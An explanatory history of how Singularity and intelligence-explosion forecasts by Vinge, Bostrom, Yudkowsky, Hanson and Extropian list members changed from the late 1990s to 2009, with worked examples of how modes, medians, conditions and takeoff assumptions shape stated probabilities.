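# How AI-risk advocates' stated probabilities of a near-term Singularity have changed since the late 1990s

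## What the numbers measure and how to compare them

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence exists and begins to drive further progress. People have predicted dates for it, or for something close to it, since the 1960s. From the late 1990s on, many of those dates came from AI-risk advocates, people who publicly argue that advanced AI is dangerous. The group grew out of the transhumanists of the 1990s, who wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Many of those transhumanists were looking forward to the Singularity at the time, but they are still part of the group's history.

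These forecasts also use several related terms. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI, quickly raising its capability far above the human level. Superintelligence means an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though the definition varies slightly between surveys and between authors. Takeoff speed is the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone (the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now uses several). A target date is the year by which a project's members hope to succeed, which may not be the year they think most likely.

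P(doom), the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI, often appears next to a timeline, and the two are easy to confuse. Someone can think superintelligence is nearly certain by 2040 and a catastrophe is unlikely, or think superintelligence is a century away and expect it to cause a catastrophe.

Writers have never kept strictly to these meanings. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses "intelligence explosion" and "Singularity" as synonyms. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "Singularity" more loosely, for the outcome of accelerating technology in general. According to the magazine Maisonneuve (2010), Yudkowsky used to ask Kurzweil from the audience whether the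 Singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Outsiders still grouped the two men together. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan admitted that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because Horgan had taken him for Kurzweil's disciple.

### Two early forecasts

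The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

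Good's words give only one probability, more than 50% by the end of 2000, and don't show whether he thought 1980 or 1999 the likelier year. The paper's note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, dates the first draft to April 1963, so the forecast looked nearly 38 years ahead. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue of forecasts by the research group AI Impacts, also gives a central date for a 1970 paper by Good, which is 1993, give or take a decade. Good also expected a short takeoff, or at least a cheap one. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the filmmaker James Barrat, quotes a passage in which Good reckoned that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

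The second starting point is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge quoted Good's argument and forecast, and treated superhuman intelligence as the essential feature of the event, whether or not it came from AI. The essay listed four routes: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge concluded from the hardware trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

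Vinge's essay also describes a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that is 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually assume. If so, the computers of the day might have had only a ten-billionth of the brain's power. Vinge acknowledged that if this minority was right, there might never be a Singularity.

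Vinge attached no percentage to "surprised", so the strength of his forecast depends on how the word is read. If it means less than one chance in ten at each end, the window holds more than 80% of the probability. If it means less than one in four, the window could hold only a little over half. The essay also gives a horizon of thirty years from 1993, which is 2023. Readers who take that date as the forecast will differ by seven years from those who use the end of the window, 2030.

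### One forecast, four reports

Even one forecaster's percentages can seem to contradict each other. The table below shows an invented forecast of human-level AI, dated the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance that human-level AI arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 5% | 5% |
| 2029–2030 | 10% (5% a year) | 15% |
| 2031 | 6% | 21% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% (4% a year) | 37% |
| 2036–2040 | 13% (2.6% a year) | 50% |
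| 2041–2060 | 27% | 77% |
| 2061–2100 | 18% | 95% |
| Later or never | 5% | 100% |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2031. The median year, by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2040. The 90% range, which leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, runs from 2029 to 2100. The probability by the end of 2030 is 15%.

All four accurately describe the same belief. One newspaper could run the headline "expert's likeliest year for human-level AI is 2031" and another "expert doubts human-level AI will come before 2040", and both would be correct. The median is nine years later than the mode because the long tail of late dates delays the median but hardly affects the mode. This forecaster also gives a 79% chance that the modal year will pass without the event, so anyone who scores the forecast in 2032 by checking only that year will probably be wrong to call it a failure.

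Some of the difference between two published numbers may also come from how the question was worded. AI Impacts found modest evidence that people give later forecasts when they are given a year and asked for the probability than when they are given a probability and asked for the year.

Forecasts can also differ in the event they predict. The AI Impacts catalogue gives 2029 as Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and about 2045 as his date for the Singularity. The dates refer to separate events, so they don't show that he changed his mind.

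### From human-level AI to an explosion

A forecast of an intelligence explosion needs a date for human-level AI and also a view on takeoff. For an explosion by year T, the forecaster takes each year t up to T, multiplies the chance that human-level AI arrives in that year by the chance that takeoff then needs no more than the remaining time, and adds up the results:

P(explosion by T) = Σ P(human-level AI in year t) × P(takeoff within T − t years, given human-level AI in year t)

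Suppose the forecaster in the table gives a 40% chance to a takeoff of one year, 30% to a takeoff of ten years, and 30% to no explosion at all. For an explosion by the end of 2040, the one-year takeoff requires human-level AI by the end of 2039, which has a chance of 47.4%. The ten-year takeoff requires it by the end of 2030, at 15%. The sum is 0.4 × 47.4% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 23%. The same person can therefore say "50% by 2040" and "23% by 2040" in one conversation without contradiction. (The sum assumes that takeoff speed doesn't depend on the date. Someone who expects faster takeoffs later, for instance because there will be more computers to run the AI on, would need a different figure for each year.)

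A second forecaster might give human-level AI only a 23% chance by the end of 2039 but feel sure that an intelligence explosion would follow within a year. That forecaster also arrives at 23%, despite disagreeing with the first about how likely human-level AI is by then and how likely an explosion is to follow it.

"Fast" and "slow" need numbers attached, since their meaning shifts even within one author's work. In 2003 notes for a reprint of his 1993 essay, Vinge called a takeoff "hard" if it lasted a few hundred hours and "soft" if it lasted decades or even more than a century (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*). In a 2005 talk, he said a hard takeoff would last perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one would last years (Vinge, 2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*). A five-year takeoff is therefore soft by the 2005 definition but neither hard nor soft by the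 2003 one.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, posted before the author's 2011 book on open science, used a simpler chain with a horizon of 100 years. Event A is the building of computers with at least human intelligence. Event B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence. Event C is the resulting transformation of the world, which Nielsen calls the Singularity. Since C requires B and B requires A,

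p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where the bar means "given". Nielsen didn't argue for particular values. The essay asks instead what range a reasonable person could defend for each factor:

| Factor | Reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A), human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B given A), rapid self-improvement | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C given B), transformation of the world | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
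| Product, p(C) | 0.2% to just over 70% | roughly 1% to 50% |

Nielsen based these bounds on how little anyone knew. He argued that a person would need a deep insight into how human thought works that nobody yet had to put p(A) at 0.01. A value of 0.99, he thought, required being sure that no unknown obstacle lay ahead and that civilisation would not suffer a major collapse within the century.

A commenter under the essay objected that if every step gets a default range of about 0.1 to 0.9, the answer depends on how many steps one chooses to list. If human-level AI is split into three steps with a floor of 0.1 each, its floor drops from 10% to 0.1%. Nielsen replied that the equation holds for any chain in which each event requires the one before, and that careless splitting commits the sceptic to absurd claims. For example, four extra steps at 0.5 each cut the probability to a sixteenth.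 If those steps concern whether people let the machines run freely, the sceptic is claiming a 93% chance that people will build such machines and then keep them locked up. This reply deals with careless splitting but doesn't quite answer the objection, because the default ranges still came from a general sense of uncertainty rather than evidence about each step.

Another commenter pointed out that C could happen without B, since software minds that people could copy quickly and run at high speed might transform the world without ever improving themselves. Vinge's routes through biology and networks also fall outside the chain. The product is best read as the probability of one path over a century. For a forecast to 2030 or 2040, p(A) would have to be a good deal smaller for most people.

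### Conditions

Many forecasts assume that there will be no major war, or that governments won't deliberately slow AI down. The stated probability applies only if that assumption holds. For example, a forecaster might give the event a 60% chance by 2040 if nothing disrupts the work, and put the chance of a disruption at 25%. The overall probability is 45% if a disruption would rule out the event by 2040, or 52.5% if it would only halve the chance. Advocates who campaign for a slowdown have a particular reason to forecast this way, because they want to describe what happens if their campaign fails.

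Nielsen's estimate is unconditional. When a commenter objected that it ignored solar flares and extinction, Nielsen replied that the thinking behind the ranges already included such events. Vinge's forecast, by contrast, became conditional over time. In 1993 he wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world fears it. In *The Singularity* (2008), a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he stood by 2030 "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes". *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept the 2005–2030 window and called the Singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future.

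Someone can truthfully use that phrase while thinking that the Singularity probably won't happen, for example if they give 40% to a catastrophe, 35% to the Singularity and 25% to everything else. Vinge had said in the 2005 talk that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing".

### Gaps and distortions in the record

People who repeat a forecast tend to drop its conditions and hedges. Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the slides for a talk in San Francisco, includes the qualifier "non-catastrophic". *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand's summary for the host, omits the qualifier and has Vinge calling a Singularity in the next few decades "the most likely outcome". In the 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, Horgan wrote that it would happen "no later than 2030, according to Vinge", although Vinge's own, conditional version appeared in the same issue. Horgan was also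 describing a different event, Kurzweil's merger of human and machine minds, ending in immortal software people. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quotes Vinge's original remark, that he would "personally be surprised" if the Singularity had not happened by then, directly under a headline that turns it into a prediction.

Early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists five reasons to expect this. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. Also, someone who expects human-level AI after 2050 may never mention it, and so never be counted as having made a prediction (AI Impacts, 2015). A related AI Impacts page, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, says that optimists are more likely to enter the field. The group thinks median dates from public statements and surveys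 differ by less than a decade. A difference of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 2060, but it could account for most of the gap between forecasts of 2030 and 2038.

Much of the early material was informal, such as a line in an email or an answer to a question after a talk, and some of the mailing lists survive only in part, so a missing forecast is poor evidence that nobody made one. In his bibliography, Vinge asks for help finding a remark by Good that he remembered from the 1960s. Good's last statement on the subject was also nearly lost. His 1965 paper had opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In 1998, in a short biography he wrote for an award ceremony, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.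 Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, in a bundle of papers from Good's former assistant.

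## 1996 to 2002: dates from computer speed and from the builders' own plans

Most of the forecasts that survive from the late 1990s are emails to the Extropians list, a discussion group for transhumanists who were very optimistic about technology. In *Sites* (1996), an email sent to the list on 18 November, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote that the page included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, but in these years he was more afraid that the Singularity would come too late. That fear shaped most of the dates he gave up to 2002.

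### Doublings that add up to three years

Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, put the page's argument into six lines for a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine. It starts from the observation that computers double in power every eighteen months. Human researchers do the work behind each doubling, so the eighteen months are a measure of researchers' time. Suppose that computers one day match human researchers and take over the job. Their first doubling still takes eighteen months. After it they think twice as fast, and get through the next eighteen months' worth of work in nine. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and so on:

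18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 18 × 2 = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years. In Yudkowsky's words, three years after computers match human researchers, "computing power goes to infinity".

To estimate when computers would match the brain, Yudkowsky assumed that the brain needed 10^17 operations per second and that the computers of 1996 could perform 10^12. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes about 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, that is just under 25 years, or from November 1996 to the autumn of 2021. Adding three more years gives late 2024, and Yudkowsky's message dates the Singularity to "approximately 2025".

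The year 2021 also appears in a later version of the page, which the blogger Laurel Papworth quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). There it is the year in which computers match the brain, not the date of the Singularity. That version uses doublings of two years, so its series adds up to four years instead of three. Two-year doublings can't have produced the 2021 date from the 1996 figures, though, because 16.6 of them would last until 2030. A small change in the assumed doubling time therefore moves the date by most of a decade. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson quoted another version, which had computers reaching human equivalence around 2035.

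Yudkowsky didn't put much weight on the argument either. In the 1996 message he called it "totally implausible". He thought it too optimistic because bacteria in a dish would outweigh the world within days if they kept doubling, and they never do. But he also thought it too pessimistic, since AI researchers, unlike bacteria, can think, and might improve the quality of their thought as well as its speed. When Hanson criticised the argument in 1998, Yudkowsky replied that it was only an illustration of positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would go on for ever.

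The argument also assumes that as soon as a computer can perform as many operations as a brain, somebody will have a program that does research as well as a person.

### Bostrom's range for the hardware

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for expecting superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century". He treated hardware and software separately. He wrote the paper in 1997, when the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and used two estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

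Bostrom got the higher estimate of the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. The lower estimate, 10^14, came from Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose figures Vinge had also used. Moravec compared the human retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Bostrom thought the brain was probably quite redundant, with large groups of neurons firing together just to make a signal detectable above the noise, so the true figure could be well below the higher estimate but not much above it.

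The table shows the arithmetic from December 1997, next to the dates in the paper.

| Operations per second | Doublings needed | If they take 12 months | If they take 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | none given |

The unrounded product reproduces Bostrom's 2015 and 2024 exactly, so he may have calculated with it and rounded only in the text.

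These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have a comparable machine to experiment on. He also doubted that Moore's law, the trend behind the doublings, had much predictive power beyond about 2012. The dates for 10^14 fall within that period but the dates for 10^17 fall after it, so the upper half of the range depends on a trend that Bostrom was reluctant to extend that far.

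For the software, he proposed copying the brain's basic principles. Researchers would need to know its learning rules and the rough wiring of a newborn's cortex, and could then let the system learn from cameras and microphones as a child does. Bostrom's estimate of how long neuroscience would take to find this out was "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", which means 2012. He had some evidence that there might not be very much to find. Experimenters had routed visual signals into the hearing part of young ferrets' brains, and that tissue had learned to process sight. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex is such a general-purpose learner, an engineer wouldn't have to copy a separate inborn design for every mental ability. Bostrom accepted that the approach could be unexpectedly difficult if the brain relied on a huge amount of inborn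 wiring.

An AI of this kind needs both the hardware and the neuroscience, so it cannot be built until the later of the two is ready. On the low estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware is ready by 2008 and the neuroscience by 2012. On the high estimate, the hardware comes last, in 2015 or 2024, or as late as 2034 with the extra decade for ordinary laboratories, which is roughly the end of the first third of the century.

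Bostrom pointed out that the low estimate of 10^14 operations depends on programmers replacing groups of a thousand neurons with something that does the same job using much less computation. They might learn how to do that only by first building a whole brain without this shortcut, in which case the shortcut would come too late to bring human-level AI forward.

Bostrom expected the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to be short, but he gave no figure. Even if nobody improved the software, chips would double in speed in eighteen months, and the AI would then think twice as fast. One AI could also copy another's skills without repeating the training. He considered whether people might stop the work because they feared for the survival of the species, but thought it would probably continue because of the money and military advantage at stake. His dates therefore include no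 delay for safety.

The paper gives no probability for its conclusion, and many readers took "the case for" as a prediction. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he gave the conclusion a probability of less than 50%. In a postscript of August 2000, he reported that hardware was somewhat ahead of schedule, since IBM was planning a machine with over 10^15 operations per second for about 2005. He added in brackets that software progress was harder to quantify. This was the weak point of every forecast of this type. Much later, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that the date of AI depends on three factors, of which only computing power can be extrapolated from a graph, and that not knowing either of the others ruins the prediction.

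### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity

Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test anything, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Michael Nielsen. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge answered the comments, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone on the Extropians list could join the discussion.

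The critics said little against Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and mostly argued about what would happen after the first human-level AI. Vinge had suggested that the human era might end within a month or two of the first superhuman intelligence, or even within a day or two.

Hanson's main objection was that improvements get harder. Students learn the most valuable ideas first, so later years of schooling add less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but the rise had not sped up. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, but the pace of Moore's law had stayed about the same because the designs had become more difficult too. Hanson also argued that a faster mind lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, so the economy jumps but doesn't necessarily grow faster afterward. He did expect a wider variety of minds, including uploads (people copied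 into computers), to begin appearing within a century.

On the mailing list he applied the same objection to Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings, and a little algebra shows how much depends on it. Suppose that each doubling of computer speed requires r times as much research as the one before. The AI researchers have become twice as fast in the meantime, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last. If r is less than 2, the total is

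18 ÷ (1 − r/2) months

Yudkowsky's total of three years holds only if r is 1, meaning that the research never gets harder. If r is 1.5, the total is six years. If r is 2, the growing difficulty cancels out the gain in speed, so every doubling still takes eighteen months. If r is above 2, progress slows down.

Hanson's evidence supports an r greater than 1, because if the research effort grew while the doubling time stayed constant, the work must have been getting harder. But his evidence doesn't show that r is as high as 2. If the effective research effort, counting both people and their tools, had grown by 20% during each doubling period, r would be 1.2, and the series would still reach infinity in 45 months. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures for how many people were doing this research, data that could have settled the matter.

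Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that human-level AI would come eventually but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and hadn't yet worked out how to raise it. An AI that was merely fast would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought the step to much greater intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Even if it came suddenly, he argued, the new minds would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies before they could change much. He cited office computers, which businesses had used for decades before productivity visibly improved.

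Another commenter, Alexander Chislenko, objected to the hardware argument. If programmers can model a small insect now and have computers a million times faster in forty years, he wrote, all they will get is a lot of very fast insects. In his replies, Vinge raised a more general version of this worry: the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each of Bostrom's sixteen doublings would then add the same small amount. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but he considered it the most plausible reason why the Singularity might never happen.

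Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one. Asked to weigh the outcomes, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by no Singularity at all because programmers never learn to manage complexity, and called betting on it "really foolish". Hanson then gave up, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions on how soon the Singularity would come and how fast it would happen, but didn't regard them as part of his concept and wasn't willing to defend them.

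Yudkowsky answered Hanson and More at greater length in *Singularity Analysis*, where he based the case for rapid self-improvement on the details of his own design for a seed AI, an AI built to redesign itself until it surpasses humans. This made his view of takeoff hard to separate from his confidence in a program nobody had written yet.

### A forecaster who meant to build it

In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the list that he could have a superhuman AI running within five years if he had as much computing power as a brain and something like a Manhattan Project to help. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He wrote that he believed it would happen because he personally thought he could do it.

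In his formal comment for Hanson's discussion, he distinguished his target date for the Singularity from his guess at when it would really come. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and explained that this was a target. His guess had been the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030. For the next three years he kept giving both sorts of date, often in the same message, and readers regularly mixed them up.

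Yudkowsky's estimates from March 1999 survive in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, where another list member, den Otter (1999), quoted them in disagreement. Yudkowsky's "most realistic estimate" for a seed AI that surpasses humans was 2020. His most optimistic date for Elisson, the seed AI he planned to build, was 2006. He expected "nanowar", a war with weapons made by molecular machines, before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less".

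The catastrophe Yudkowsky had in mind when he gave that last figure was nanowar, which AI was supposed to prevent, though a reader today would probably take the figure as a P(doom) of at least 70%. His realistic dates put the war at least five years before the AI, so he told den Otter that he wasn't being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept. Den Otter thought AI was the greater danger. He argued that nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a mind far beyond ours would have everyone at its mercy. He wanted to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself. His view of the danger of AI was closer to the one Yudkowsky later became known for.

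In September 1999 another reader asked where the 2020 date came from and what the letters CRNS beside it meant. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, replied that they stood for "Current Rate No Singularity". He thought AI researchers would need until then "if I'm not running things", but he would like to have it done by 2005.

A month later, *The next 100 months* (1999) set out Yudkowsky's "hoped-for timeline" to the hour. Nothing much happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which didn't exist yet in 1999, asks for the use of a day on which computer owners all over the world donate their spare capacity to charity. The seed AI starts on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. US Eastern time it begins to rewrite itself wholesale, and the Singularity takes place at 2 p.m. The schedule would be absurd as a forecast, but it shows that Yudkowsky wanted a takeoff so fast and quiet that nobody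 would have time to panic, and that he thought five hours were enough for it.

### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced in a mailing list post, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), that the plan was now public and that "assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010". The plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), covers topics ranging from a new programming language to the recruitment of millionaires. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that 2005 would be better than 2010, and that the target was "not the most likely date". He chose 2010 because he thought AI would probably have to arrive by then to come before more dangerous inventions.

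He worked the deadline out from a set of CRNS dates. Each measures how far away a technology is if the world carries on at its current pace and none of the other technologies on the list arrives first. AI was at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Only for nanotechnology did he give anything like a full distribution:

- a 95% chance that it would come between 2002 and 2020
- a 65% chance that it would come between 2007 and 2015
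- a median year of 2012, which recent breakthroughs and investments had since moved to 2010 or earlier

Without intervention, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI, and nuclear war, nanowar or something worse to follow soon afterwards. His projection ended with the destruction of the world. He thought AI could make up the ten years because it was relatively easy to speed up with money. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology, a gap he considered hopeless.

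Yudkowsky's 2020 date assumes that nobody has nanocomputers, yet by his own curve there was at most a 5% chance that nanotechnology would not arrive by 2020. If nanotechnology came first and people survived, he hoped the enormous computers it made possible could run a crude seed AI by brute force, which would bring the Singularity soon afterwards. The 2020 date was therefore less a forecast of when the Singularity would happen than a measure of how far away it was, which he used to decide how hard to push.

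The plan called for about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. After the Singularity Institute started in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note saying much of the document was obsolete. He now believed a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. In another early text, he said he didn't "project" the Singularity but had a target date of 2005. He thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him $100 million a year. He added that the Institute would like to finish around 2008.

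### The curve of October 2001

In October 2001 Spike Jones, a list member who expected a hard takeoff in about fifty years, asked what to call the different schools of thought. Dan Clemmensen, a data network engineer, suggested sorting people by the date they expected. His own date was 2006, Yudkowsky's appeared to be 2008, and most "mainstream" projections fell between 2020 and 2050. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, objected to being given a single year. He described the Singularity's timing as a curve that peaked in 2008–2010, "falling off to below 5% at 2005 and 2020". He was assuming that world events continued more or less as usual, without a nuclear war for instance, and that there was a Singularity Institute.

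It is the most precise forecast he gave in these years, and it can be read in two quite different ways. "Below 5%" may refer to the total probability on each side of the range. On that reading, there is less than a 5% chance that the Singularity comes before 2005 and less than a 5% chance that it comes after 2020 or never. The probability of a Singularity by 2020 is then more than 95%, and the probability of one between 2005 and 2020 is more than 90%.

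But "below 5% at 2020" could also describe the curve's height at 2020. The chance of a Singularity in that single year would then be under 5%, which is a much weaker claim. The invented curve below fits this reading, since it peaks in 2008–2010 and is under 5% in both 2005 and 2020.

| Period | Chance in each year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | 1% | 3% |
| 2005 | 3% | 6% |
| 2006 | 4% | 10% |
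| 2007 | 5% | 15% |
| 2008–2010 | 6% | 33% |
| 2011–2013 | 5% | 48% |
| 2014–2016 | 4% | 60% |
| 2017–2020 | 3% | 72% |
| Later or never | | 100% |

Here the probability of a Singularity by 2020 is 72%, and the median year is 2014, several years after the peak. The same sentence is therefore consistent with either a less than 5% chance or a 28% chance of no Singularity by 2020.

A message Yudkowsky wrote three months later suggests that the two years he gave in October were the tails of his estimate. Someone on the list believed he had predicted a hard takeoff in 2006, but had found a range of 2008 to 2025 in the archive, dated January 2001, and asked whether anything had changed. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he didn't remember the earlier prediction and that his current range was 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". The outer dates are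 the same two years as in October, and here they are clearly the ends of a range.

A few years later, after the writer Kevin Kelly had included the early end of this range in a list of predictions, Yudkowsky explained how he had chosen it. His real guess was 2008 to 2015, and he had moved both dates outwards until it no longer seemed very likely that the Singularity would fall outside them. He had no separate argument for the wider range, only a feeling about how wrong the guess could be, so anything that biased the guess would also have biased the range. If "not very likely" meant about 5% at each end, this agrees with the tails reading of the October curve, but he never gave a number.

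On either reading the curve was conditional, and he didn't say how likely the conditions were. In 1999 he had given humanity a 30% chance at best. That estimate is compatible with a 95% probability within the minority of futures in which nothing went badly wrong.

The condition about the Institute is just as important. Yudkowsky's date for AI was 2020 without his involvement, and his peak was 2008–2010 with the Institute at work. If he hadn't changed his mind about anything else, he was crediting a year-old organisation with bringing the Singularity forward by ten years or more. Anyone who accepted his other beliefs about AI but doubted that the Institute would make much difference had reason to go back to 2020.

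### Dates on a list of enthusiasts

Clemmensen's prediction shows that a confident date sometimes had little basis. Clemmensen (2001) returned to the list after a few years away and wrote, in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, that in 1996 he had predicted a Singularity "no later than 2006" and still thought so. In the same message, he said he had once advised people to disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance. In January 2002, Yudkowsky told the list that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who predicted 2006. Clemmensen (2002), in *Re: We're stuck with each other*, then warned readers to be very careful with the date because it was "arbitrary"; in 1996 he had simply said ten years.

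He kept defending it anyway. As far as he could tell, everyone who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, and so closer to his. Yudkowsky's ranges fit this claim, since his January 2002 range starts three years earlier and ends five years earlier than his January 2001 range. But the people he was describing had chosen to join the list and stay on it, and anyone whose date had moved much later was less likely to be on it.

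The most committed advocates had their own group by then. According to a 1999 notice, *LIST: Singularitarians*, the group's members were interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible", and the organiser could turn applicants down. For people with that aim, a date was partly a statement of what they planned to do. Programmers and donors could use it to judge how much time was left, and 2010 gave them far more reason to act than 2040. Missing the target wouldn't necessarily prove anyone wrong about AI, because the cause could be a lack of money or a late start. That excuse wasn't available for the October 2001 curve, which already assumed a working Institute.

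Clemmensen's second defence of his date would have worked for almost any date. He argued that if exponential change drives the Singularity, most people will see no clear sign of it until it is nearly upon them. Alternatively, the world's computers might already be powerful enough for a single breakthrough by one person or a small group to set it off without warning. In that case, an uneventful 2003 or 2004 would have given him no reason to change his mind about 2006.

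## 2002 to 2009: withdrawn dates and the argument over speed

In January 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky still expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2020, most likely between 2008 and 2015. By the end of 2008 he was writing at length about the intelligence explosion without giving a year for it. No known dated message shows him withdrawing or replacing the 2002 range, so the change shows only in later remarks.

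In the broadest of these, an undated notice about his early writings, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he does not share. The notice covers the 2005 and 2010 targets and the curve of October 2001, but not the range he gave in January 2002. His only comment on that range is an undated remark, which a reader later found and quoted online, that "a few years back" he would have said 2005 to 2020. He evidently no longer held that view by then, but the quoted passage gives no new range.

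### Safety before speed

Yudkowsky's early dates had partly been a plan to finish as soon as possible. By May 2004, when the Singularity Institute published his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he had turned to the question of what goals to give an AI powerful enough to remake the world. He called an AI with suitable goals a Friendly AI. He proposed, roughly, that it should work out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, so that the programmers would not impose their own opinions.

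Yudkowsky's explanation of the change comes mostly from 2008, several years after the event. In a series of autobiographical blog posts that autumn, he recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. On that assumption, any delay is a loss. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a post from that December in which he looked back on his "reckless youth". He had thought that because being smart was good, it was best to be as smart as possible as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having unlimited computing power and realised that he could go on enlarging his mind for ever, but that this didn't tell him what a mind was for. The account may be accurate, but it is a recollection, and it concerns his values rather than his forecasts.

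Other posts in the same book give his reasons as of 2008. By then he thought that an AI built by people with a shallow understanding of intelligence would, by default, end up with the wrong goals and keep them for ever. He argued that anyone who managed to build an AI without knowing how it worked would have no grounds for expecting a good result. He wanted a design that could rewrite itself a billion times and was guaranteed to keep the same goals.

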